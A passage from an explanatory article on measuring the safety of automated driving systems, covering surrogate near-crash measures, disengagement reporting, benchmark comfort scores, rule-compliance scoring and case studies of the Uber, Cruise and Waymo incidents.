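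| Shape ξ | Expected conflicts below 0.7 s, out of 100 | Conflicts for each crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11 | 59,000 |
| 0 | 14 | 790 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 165 |

Chance could easily produce the difference between 11 and 16 close encounters, so an analyst could hardly use these data to choose between the three curves. Yet the highest crash estimate is more than 350 times the lowest. Recording more conflicts narrows the range of estimates, but the analyst still has to assume that the curve keeps the same form where there are no data. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) criticises extreme value models for relying on this assumption. It also notes that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and concludes that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

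The method makes a physical assumption as well as its mathematical one, namely that a crash is a slightly more severe conflict. That may be reasonable for two attentive drivers who misjudge a gap, but it fits badly when a driver is asleep, because the driver's near-crashes when awake come from a different process. Astarita and Giofré instead simulate driver error directly. A simulated driver stops reacting for a set time and continues at the same speed, and software calculates what the car would hit and with how much energy. This includes collisions with trees and barriers, which ordinary conflict measures ignore. The result depends on how often and for how long real drivers stop reacting, so both have to be measured.

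### Adding up different kinds of near-crash

Adding different types of conflict together can distort the assessment of an automated driving system even if the conversion rate for each type is exactly right, as *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* (Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan, 2025) describes.

Suppose human drivers on some set of roads have 900 rear-end near-crashes and 100 near-crashes with crossing traffic. One severe injury occurs for every 1,000 rear-end near-crashes and one for every 50 crossing near-crashes. An automated system halves the number of rear-end near-crashes and doubles the number of crossing ones.

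| Type | Near-crashes, human | Near-crashes, system | Near-crashes per severe injury | Severe injuries, human | Severe injuries, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 900 | 450 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Crossing | 100 | 200 | 50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | | 2.90 | 4.45 |

In this example, near-crashes fall by 35% but expected severe injuries rise by 53%. The near-crash total is misleading because it weights every near-crash equally, even though each crossing near-crash corresponds to 20 times as many expected injuries as each of the others.

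The remedy is to divide the near-crash count for each type of scenario by a multiplier, the number of near-crashes that correspond to one severe event, before adding the counts. In the SHRP 2 data, Bärgman and colleagues found about 115 near-crashes per severe crash when the instrumented car ran into the one ahead, and about 16 when a car turned across another's path. With these multipliers, the counts in the example correspond to 14.1 severe crashes for the human drivers and 16.4 for the system. The system is still worse, by 17% instead of 53%, although it looked much better on the raw total.

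The multipliers are uncertain because severe crashes are rare even in SHRP 2. One analysis that Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite counted only 98 crashes in its most severe category. If 20 of those were in one scenario, chance alone would make that scenario's multiplier uncertain by about 40% in either direction.

The correction also assumes that a system that prevents half of the near-crashes of some type prevents half of the severe crashes of that type. Bärgman and colleagues warn that this assumption may often be unjustified. A system could even reduce one while increasing the other.

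### Why the link can break for automated drivers

Suppose a new planner cuts conflicts from 100 to 50, but the chance that a conflict ends in a crash rises from 1% to 4%. The expected number of crashes then doubles from 1 to 2.

This could happen if the planner brakes early for everything it recognises. Most conflicts would disappear, and those left would involve things it fails to recognise, such as an overturned lorry, for which it might not brake at all. A human driver who comes too close to the car in front has usually just noticed it, but a planner in the same position may still not have detected it. When conflicts fall by half, crashes fall only if the chance of a crash per conflict has less than doubled, and the conflict count doesn't measure that chance.

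Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, found that drivers following another car look away from the road less often and for less time as time to collision (TTC) shortens. Any rate for estimating crashes from near misses that is based on human data therefore includes the effect of people looking up as danger approaches. A computer that monitors the road constantly doesn't change its attention this way, and its failures may not become less likely as TTC shortens.

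Surrogate safety measures can also overstate risk. *Application of surrogate safety measures in higher levels of automated vehicles* (Tafidis and Pirdavani, 2023) reviews 17 simulation studies that used 11 different measures. Automated cars can react faster than people and so follow more closely, which means a threshold suited to people may raise false alarms. Tafidis and Pirdavani still consider the measures suitable for comparing the safety of automated vehicles, but they also report that nobody could check the measures against past crashes, so the evidence for this is thin.

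Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied recordings from Waymo and Lyft test cars at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. The automated cars kept larger safety margins than human drivers did, but their caution could create situations that human drivers did not expect and that might be unsafe. If a hesitant robotaxi causes the driver behind it to swerve into someone else, a count of the robotaxi's own close passes may miss the event.

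Rahmani and colleagues also found notable differences between the Waymo and Lyft cars, so a single conversion rate for all automated vehicles may be no better than one taken from human drivers.

### What the crash records of robotaxis add

Waymo's low crash rates agree only in direction with the finding of larger margins. The Waymo recordings that Rahmani and colleagues used last about 570 hours, or some 14,000 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. That distance would produce 0.02 crashes at the rate of reportable crashes that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for Waymo. The Lyft recordings, at a little over 1,000 hours, are also far too short to estimate a crash rate. A proper test would need conflicts and crashes from the same miles, for several fleets or software versions, because one company with wide margins and a low crash rate is a single data point.

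The crash figures suggest that the human pyramid doesn't fit Waymo. By the Insurance Institute's comparison, Waymo's cars had 32 reportable crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. By Waymo's own comparison, they had 5 serious crashes for every 100. If both figures hold for the same fleet, a reportable Waymo crash is only about a sixth as likely to be serious as a human one. This fraction is rough because the figures come from different periods and use different benchmarks. Someone who used the human ratio to predict Waymo's serious crashes from its reportable ones would have predicted about six times too many. For a different system, the same method could predict too few serious crashes.

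Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead, because people do not report every crash. In SHRP 2, sensors recorded every contact, but by Knipling and af Wåhlberg's figures only about 17% of the crashes either had significant potential for injury or were serious enough to report to the police. If a company logged every contact, comparing its total with police records of human crashes would overstate its relative crash rate about sixfold. This is a good reason to restrict the comparison to crashes that people would report, as the Insurance Institute did, or to serious ones, which are hard to overlook.

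### Takeovers

During road tests, a test driver often sits behind the wheel and takes control when something goes wrong. Engineers call this a disengagement. For years, California required companies with a testing permit to report disengagements annually, and the figures in these reports were among the few safety figures that outsiders could compare across companies.

California ended that requirement in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department says it dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports included precautionary and routine interventions, so they partly reflected how cautious a company's drivers were.

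The old rule told companies to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take over. Companies had to judge for themselves when a takeover was necessary for safety. Suppose two companies each test the same software for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they take over 200 times, or once every 500 miles. The second tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over 10 times, or once every 10,000 miles. The second company's software appears 20 times better in the reports, although the only difference is that its drivers take more risks.

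Routes also affect the number of disengagements. A company that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a city centre will probably report more of them, even if its software is improving. The count is more informative for comparing software versions within one company, if the roads and the instructions to drivers stay the same.

A takeover also makes it hard to tell whether it was necessary, because nobody sees what the car would have done next. The same is true when a person interrupts a software agent. Engineers can replay the moment in a simulator and leave the software in control, but they have to assume how everyone else would have behaved. In Olleja's work, crashes that researchers generated artificially from ordinary driving data were less severe than real ones and led to inaccurate estimates of how much a safety system would help. A replay may therefore be better for identifying takeovers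 that prevented a collision than for estimating how bad the collision would have been.

Under the new California rules, companies report a takeover only when a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. According to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, which covered a late draft, companies testing driverless cars would report such failures monthly and those with permits to deploy them quarterly. The legal news site Inside Global Tech lists further duties in the final rules, including reporting collisions, miles driven, traffic violations and immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs someone to intervene.

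The narrower definition removes many harmless takeovers, but it could also remove some serious ones. Suppose a learned planner pulls out into a gap that is too small while its sensors and computers are working normally, and the test driver brakes just in time. A company might not class the planner's dangerous choice as a malfunction. The department says interested parties proposed the replacement metric because they wanted to avoid burdensome reporting of routine events. Companies still have some discretion over what they count.

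## Does a comfortable ride show that a policy is safe?

Near misses and takeovers happen only occasionally, but a developer can compute comfort from every second of driving. Comfort is easy to measure because the calculation needs only the car's own motion. For the same reason, the result contains no information about pedestrians, other cars or the edge of the road.

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, in m/s². Its longitudinal part comes from speeding up and braking, and its lateral part comes from turning. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. Stamping on the brake causes far more jerk than easing onto it, even when both reach the same deceleration. Yaw rate is how fast the car's heading turns, in radians per second.

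Lateral acceleration is speed multiplied by yaw rate. A car that turns 90 degrees (1.57 radians) in four seconds has a yaw rate of 0.39 rad/s. At 10 m/s its lateral acceleration is 3.9 m/s², and at 15 m/s it is 5.9 m/s².

### Where the limits come from

The most widely copied comfort limits come from nuPlan, a benchmark that tests planners in simulated scenarios of up to 15 seconds. The documentation in Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, from the self-driving company that built the benchmark, gives these values:

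| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |

The turn described above passes at 10 m/s and fails at 15 m/s. Breaking a limit at any moment fails the whole scenario. NAVSIM applies the same limits to its four-second plans (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024, *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*), and the Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* lists the same acceleration limits for an open-source driving system.

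Motional chose the values by examining recordings of expert drivers, so the values describe how skilled people drove on those roads, not how much braking a passenger can bear or an emergency requires. Other limits come from studies of passengers. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of profiles whose tightest limits come from public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance. A looser "normal" profile uses thresholds for seated passengers, and an "aggressive" one uses the extremes of observed human driving.

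### What harsh braking can reveal

Suppose two planners approach a stationary lorry at 20 m/s. The first detects it from 100 metres away and can stop by braking at 2 m/s². The second detects it from 40 metres away and has to brake at 5 m/s². Neither hits the lorry, so they have the same collision count, but the second planner fails the comfort test. It brakes harshly because it detected the lorry late, and on a wet road or at a slightly higher speed the same delay could cause a crash.

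Suppose a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop the car in about 19 metres. Within nuPlan's comfort limits, the car needs almost a second to reach its maximum braking of 4.05 m/s² and about 35 metres to stop, so it hits the child.

The overall scores of both benchmarks allow for emergency stops that are uncomfortable but necessary. Comfort carries a weight of 2 out of 12 in NAVSIM's weighted average, so braking hard to avoid a child lowers the score by at most a sixth of its maximum, while hitting the child reduces it to zero. The comfort score can be misleading on its own. To tell late detection from a justified emergency stop, an analyst also has to know when the hazard first became visible.

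### Hard braking and crashes among human drivers

Among human drivers, rough driving somewhat predicts crashes. A 2012 study by Simons-Morton and colleagues tracked 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months, using accelerometers and cameras in their cars. Teenagers who braked, turned or accelerated hard more often per mile also had more crashes and near-crashes, with a correlation of 0.60. However, the study counted crashes and near-crashes together, and a near-crash nearly always involves a sharp manoeuvre, so the correlation may partly reflect hard braking predicting more hard braking.

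*From Lagging to Leading* found that stretches of road with more hard braking also tend to have more crashes. This can help highway engineers find badly designed junctions, but it doesn't show that a driver who brakes hard more often than others on the same road is more likely to crash.

Counts of hard braking also miss drivers who don't react at all, as was the case in most of the 100-Car study's crashes with a vehicle ahead. The ride stays smooth until the impact if a driver never notices the hazard or a planner never detects it.

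Jerk may also indicate something different in a machine than in a human driver. Criticality Metrics' *Longitudinal Jerk (LongJ)*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety measures, describes using jerk to distinguish comfortable driving from angry, anxious or risky driving. In a planner, jerk can instead arise because each new plan differs slightly from the last. That might make passengers sick without making a crash more likely.

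### A test that almost every planner passes

Nearly every planner passes the comfort check on NAVSIM, so it no longer distinguishes between them. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight planners and omits comfort from its table of subscores because all eight scored at least 99.9 out of 100. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 NAVSIM results with comfort scores between 99.8 and 100, although their overall scores range from 80.9 to 92.8.

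Zhu and colleagues found that planners failed the comfort check in only 0.14% of planner–scene evaluations. Most passes weren't close. For two versions of one planner and for the human drivers, the comfort measurement nearest its limit in each scene averaged only about a third of that limit. A planner could therefore become much rougher without losing a point. Zhu and colleagues found one whose peak jerk rose after training while its comfort score hardly changed.

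This is partly because the controller of NAVSIM's simulated car smooths out much of a plan's roughness before the motion is scored. One planner's plans had an average peak braking of 1.88 m/s², but the simulated car's average peak was only 0.53 m/s².

A policy can give a comfortable ride and still be unsafe. The clearest example is a baseline that ignores its surroundings and drives straight ahead at a constant speed. It never brakes or turns, so Dauner and colleagues gave it a comfort score of 100, just above the human drivers' 99.9. On NAVSIM's training scenes, it also caused a collision at least 31% of the time and left the road 41% of the time. These scenes are harder than ordinary driving because the benchmark's designers removed those that the baseline handled well, but its comfort score was also 100 on the unfiltered scenes.

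In nuPlan's longer closed-loop scenarios, comfort scores can differ more under the same limits. In *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) report a comfort score of 95 for their planner PDM-Hybrid and 99 for a replay of the human drivers.

NAVSIM's second version adds a stricter test called extended comfort, which compares plans made from successive observations. Its root-mean-square limits are 0.7 m/s² for acceleration and 0.5 m/s³ for jerk (*CodeWAM*, 2026). The test distinguishes between planners but doesn't rank them by safety. Li, Liu and colleagues list an extended comfort score of 85.4 for a simple network that receives only the car's own motion and a navigation command, and 77.0 for DriveSuprim, which uses cameras. But DriveSuprim does better on collisions, scoring 97.5 to the simple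 network's 93.1.

### Comfort from standing still

A comfort score can also vary widely between planners and still measure the wrong thing. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, adapted nuPlan's comfort limits for much longer routes. It divides each drive into one-second segments and reports the share of segments in which the car stayed within every limit. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) tested eight models and found a correlation of 0.97 between this score and the share of time the car spent stationary.

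This was partly due to programming errors. The simulator records motion 20 times a second, but the code assumed 10, which doubled every jerk value. The code also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, so the rates appeared about 57 times too high. As a result, moving cars failed almost constantly, while a stationary car passed in every second. VAD, the model with the highest comfort score, stood still 48% of the time.

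Fixing the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stuck car was still scored as comfortable for every second it stayed stuck. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then scored comfort by distance along the route instead of by time, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Comfort had also appeared strongly opposed to good driving under the original score, but they found no sign of this with the new score when they compared models at the same speed.

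### What happens when comfort is compulsory

Rothenhäusler and colleagues directly tested how comfort limits affect collisions. They trained policies in a simulator built on recorded Waymo scenes and evaluated them on 10,000 scenes not used in training. Some policies could choose any available acceleration and steering command, while others were limited to commands that kept the car within a comfort profile.

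| Comfort limits | Vehicles that collided | Vehicles that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48% | 98.74% |
| Aggressive profile | 1.65% | 96.89% |
| Normal profile | 2.27% | 92.73% |

The first row overstates what a real car could achieve. Without limits, the simulator let a policy switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second, and the highest jerk was about 46 times the aggressive limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the low collision rate partly measured how permissive the simulator was.

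The step from the aggressive profile to the normal one is better evidence of a real conflict between comfort and safety, because people do drive at the aggressive limits. Collisions rose by more than a third when the policies could no longer brake and steer that hard. A developer could instead penalise discomfort during training, which would leave emergency manoeuvres available when they are worth the penalty. But the policy may also use them when they aren't needed.

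### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under the control of its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was sitting behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019. It reconstructed the last seconds as follows:

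| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | It reclassifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It classifies her as a bicycle again, now fully in the car's path, and begins a one-second suppression of braking |
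| 0.2 | 40 mph | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Most of the available time was lost to a perception failure unrelated to comfort. Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

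Uber's developers added the one-second suppression because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. The software delayed braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Needless braking can cause a rear-end crash as well as discomfort, so the delay wasn't only for passengers' benefit.

The software's caps on braking, set at 7 m/s², and on jerk come closest to a comfort rule. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within those caps, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. However, 7 m/s² is far beyond nuPlan's comfort limit and close to a full emergency stop, and Uber again gave false alarms as its reason for restricting extreme manoeuvres.

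The speeds in the report allow a rough estimate of how these choices affected the impact speed. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at less than 20 mph instead of 39. If it had braked as hard as nuPlan's comfort limits allow, including the limit on jerk, it would have hit her at about 36 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash; she had been looking at her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to a weak safety culture. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated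 vehicle testing. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking so that it and Uber's driving system would not interfere with each other.

During the one second when the software suppressed braking, the car slowed by about 3 mph, an average deceleration of 1.3 m/s², which is less than a third of nuPlan's braking limit.

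## Is a policy that obeys the rules safe?

Unlike comfort limits, traffic rules depend on lane markings, signals and other people on the road, so breaking a rule should be a better sign of danger. The usual summary is the compliance rate, the share of runs in which a policy breaks none of a stated set of rules. NAVSIM includes checks for a few such rules, and developers of software agents compute similar scores.

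A policy can obey the rules and still hurt someone. It can also break a rule to avoid hurting someone, or break one repeatedly without having hurt anyone so far.

### Turning a rule into a number

Take the rule that a driver must stop at a red light. Let d(t) be the distance in metres from the front bumper to the stop line at time t, positive before the line and negative beyond it. The rule applies to cars that had not reached the line when the light turned red, since a car already in the junction may finish crossing. The simplest check has two possible results:

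violation = 1 if d(t) < 0 at any moment while the light is red, otherwise 0

Signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time, allows a graded result. The rule becomes "always, if the light is red, then d ≥ 0". The statement "d ≥ 0" has a margin of d, which is positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, because one lapse is enough to break the rule. Moments when the light isn't red don't count, so:

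margin = the smallest value of d(t) while the light is red

| What the car does | Binary check | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 2 m before the line | Pass | +2 m |
| Stops 0.1 m before the line | Pass | +0.1 m |
| Stops 0.5 m past the line | Fail | −0.5 m |
| Drives across a 20 m junction | Fail | −20 m |

The margin distinguishes slightly overshooting the stop line from running the light. It can also show that each new version of a planner stops a little closer to the line, before any version breaks the rule.

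But a margin in metres does not measure danger. A car that enters 0.3 seconds after the light turns red will probably meet no cross traffic, while a car that enters ten seconds later may meet a lot. Both have a margin of −20 metres if they drive across the junction. An analyst who measured how long the light had been red would rank the second car as much worse.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) bases its violation scores on these margins but scales them from 0 to 1. Any trajectory that satisfies the rule scores 0, so the first two cars in the table would tie. The method scores each moment, combines those scores for each road user or object involved, and then combines the results into a total. To combine scores at either step, an analyst can take the worst one or add them up, and the choice can change which car looks worse.

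A speed limit shows how much such choices matter. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives three ways to score violations of a 45 km/h limit: whether the car ever exceeds it, how long the car exceeds it, and that duration multiplied by the largest excess. Suppose one car drives at 46 km/h for a minute and another at 90 km/h for ten seconds. Both get the same score on the first measure. The first car is six times worse by duration, but the second is 7.5 times worse when duration is multiplied by the largest excess.

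### Ranking the rules

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once. For these cases, Censi and colleagues proposed the rulebook, a set of violation scores with a priority ordering over the rules. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more severely, the other violates some higher-priority rule more severely. If the ordering ranks every rule against every other, the comparison starts with the highest-priority rule and moves to the next only if there is a tie.

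The ordering can be partial, which leaves some pairs of trajectories unranked. Designers can then start with rules that apply everywhere and add local rules below them without changing the existing order.

With a weighted sum, enough small faults can outweigh a collision. A rulebook prevents this by ranking rules in strict priority. But if the top rule penalises the estimated probability of a collision, the car should accept an hour's delay to reduce that probability by one in a billion. To avoid this, designers would have to treat tiny differences as ties.

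The ordering can also reflect blame instead of harm. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the object. That may be sensible, but the car would do the same even if hitting the object did more harm.

### Breaking a rule to avoid harm

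Censi and colleagues also describe a car that cannot stop in time for an obstacle but could avoid it by crossing a double solid line. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the obstacle is 15 metres away. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs almost 19 metres to stop, so if it stays in its lane it hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s. If the opposite lane is empty, swerving across the line avoids the crash. A compliance check that covers only lane markings passes the car that crashes and fails the one that swerves. A rulebook with "avoid collisions" at the top ranks the swerve higher.

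Xiao and colleagues propose a pass/fail test for whether a violation was necessary. A program searches for a trajectory that was physically possible for the car and violates the rules less badly under their priority ordering. If it finds one, the original trajectory fails. Braking into the obstacle fails because the car could have swerved across the line, but swerving also fails if the car could have stopped in time.

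The test works well when the evaluator and the car have the same information. But after the event, an evaluator may know which way a pedestrian went. A search that uses this knowledge could fail a car for a choice that was reasonable at the time.

California made a similar allowance in the deployment rules it adopted in 2018. Manufacturers had to certify that their technology was designed to comply with the state's vehicle code, except when departing from it was necessary for the safety of occupants or other road users.

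### Obeying the rules and causing harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane. A driverless Cruise taxi was travelling in that lane with a green light. It braked but ran her over, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

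Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Exponent found that the software had lost track of the woman and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to move out of traffic after a side impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The law often requires drivers to move out of traffic after a crash. In California, a driver must stop at the scene if the crash injured someone, but at the nearest place that won't impede traffic if it damaged only property. Cruise's car pulled over, which would have been correct for the crash its software had wrongly inferred. An automatic compliance check that relied on the car's own perception would have repeated the error and passed the pull-over. An evaluator needed independent evidence of where the woman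 was to catch the error.

Whether the car complied with the law before the impact is also debatable. In California, a driver with a green light must still take due care around a pedestrian in a crosswalk. "Due care" is much harder to express as a formula than a rule about stopping at a line, and an evaluator who leaves it out will count some driving as compliant that a court might not.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a month would have one every ten months to eight years on average. Until the first one, its compliance and crash records could both look good.

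The regulators' main complaints were also about what Cruise told them. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that left out the dragging.

A Waymo crash in Santa Monica may turn out to be a simpler example of harm without a violation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who had run into the road from between vehicles on her way to school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). A binary "no collisions" rule would score these two collisions the same, but Censi and colleagues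 suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to them. That energy rises roughly with the square of speed, so Waymo's figures imply that its car transferred less than a fifth of the energy the human-driven car would have.

It is not yet clear whether the car obeyed the rules. NHTSA is examining its behaviour near schools, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a queue of cars outside a school, so even if the car kept to the limit, a careful driver might have gone slower.

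### Breaking a rule without harm so far

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing where the bus hides them. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation, lists one incident and no crashes. NHTSA reasoned that because the fleet drove about two million miles a week, it had probably done the same thing before.

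The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its buses. The district's assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a Waymo, but the cameras had recorded violations since the first week of classes in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release dated 20 August |
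| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin counts 19 violations, about 1.5 a week |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB announces its own investigation |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

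Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software includes features that stop a car from impeding priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had existed for some time without causing the problem. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would move off.

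In rulebook terms, "don't impede priority vehicles" was ranked above "stay stopped for a school bus". The mistake caused no visible harm until a change elsewhere in the software made the two rules conflict, so miles driven on the earlier release could not have revealed it. The fix reversed the order of the two rules.

The violations continued after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports five of them, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars without the fix, but that cannot explain the later violations. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test session, and two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director said in School Transportation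 News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The recalled defect also does not seem to account for all the earlier violations. Atlanta's count of violations, which Blad puts at nine, begins in May 2025, before the faulty release existed. Austin's transport director said that some cars did not stop at all, but the defect affected cars that had stopped or were stopping.

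A violation on 12 January 2026 had yet another cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did, and no one was hit.

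NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether Waymo's recall worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to review the footage and act on it.

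### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo responded to the criticism partly by citing its crash record. A spokesperson told The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human benchmarks. This could be true even if the cars were unusually dangerous around school buses.

Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, two of them beside stopped school buses, where children cross. Over the same distance, a robotaxi fleet has 80% fewer of the other crashes but 20 beside school buses. Its total is about 220, so its overall rate is 78% lower than the human one. Almost nobody looking at the total would notice the 18 extra crashes beside school buses.

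Violations can reveal such a weakness early because they are tied to a particular situation. Waymo's engineers found the defect that led to the recall while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, not a collision.

But we can't tell from the published counts whether Waymo cars illegally pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo would add about 54 over a 36-week school year, or 0.8% of the total. That would be about eight times the average violation rate if Waymo cars made up 0.1% of the traffic that met stopped buses, but less than half the average if they made up 2%.

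In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars handle thousands of these encounters a week across the country. At 3,000 encounters a week, even 99.9% compliance would mean three violations a week.

### Should harmless violations count?

One reason to count violations is that harm is rare. Waymo said that none of the events in Austin involved a collision. By the calculation that RAND used for failure-free miles, 24 violations without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision risk is below 12% per violation. The true risk is surely far lower, but a regulator could not measure it until children had been injured.

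The rule against passing a stopped school bus also guards against hazards the driver can't see. A child hidden by the bus may step out, expecting traffic to wait because the stop arm is extended. Passing once when the road happens to be empty doesn't show that the next pass will be safe.

The cars in a fleet share software, so a faulty release can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cars until engineers correct it. Austin's assistant school police chief told The Texas Tribune (2026) that ticketed human drivers tend not to reoffend, while "the Waymos were not learning".

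In its recall report, Waymo emphasises that the sensors and software for detecting people kept working fully while its cars passed school buses. A slow pass by a car that monitors every direction could be much less dangerous than the same violation by a human looking at a phone. Counting the two equally would be misleading, as it is with near-crashes of different types. Waymo's chief safety officer went further, saying in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company was confident it outperformed human drivers around school buses.

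This is a good argument against converting violations into expected injuries at the human rate, but a weaker one for discounting them. Good sensors cannot see through a bus, and a car moving at 5 m/s covers several metres before it can stop for a child who steps out from behind one. The recalled defect was also a misjudgement of the situation, so the cars were passing by mistake, not because they had established that it was safe. Waymo could support its claim by publishing the number of encounters, along with the speed and the distance to the nearest person in each violation. Until it does, repeated violations are good evidence that there is a fault, but it is hard to tell from them how large the fault is.

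### How regulators use compliance

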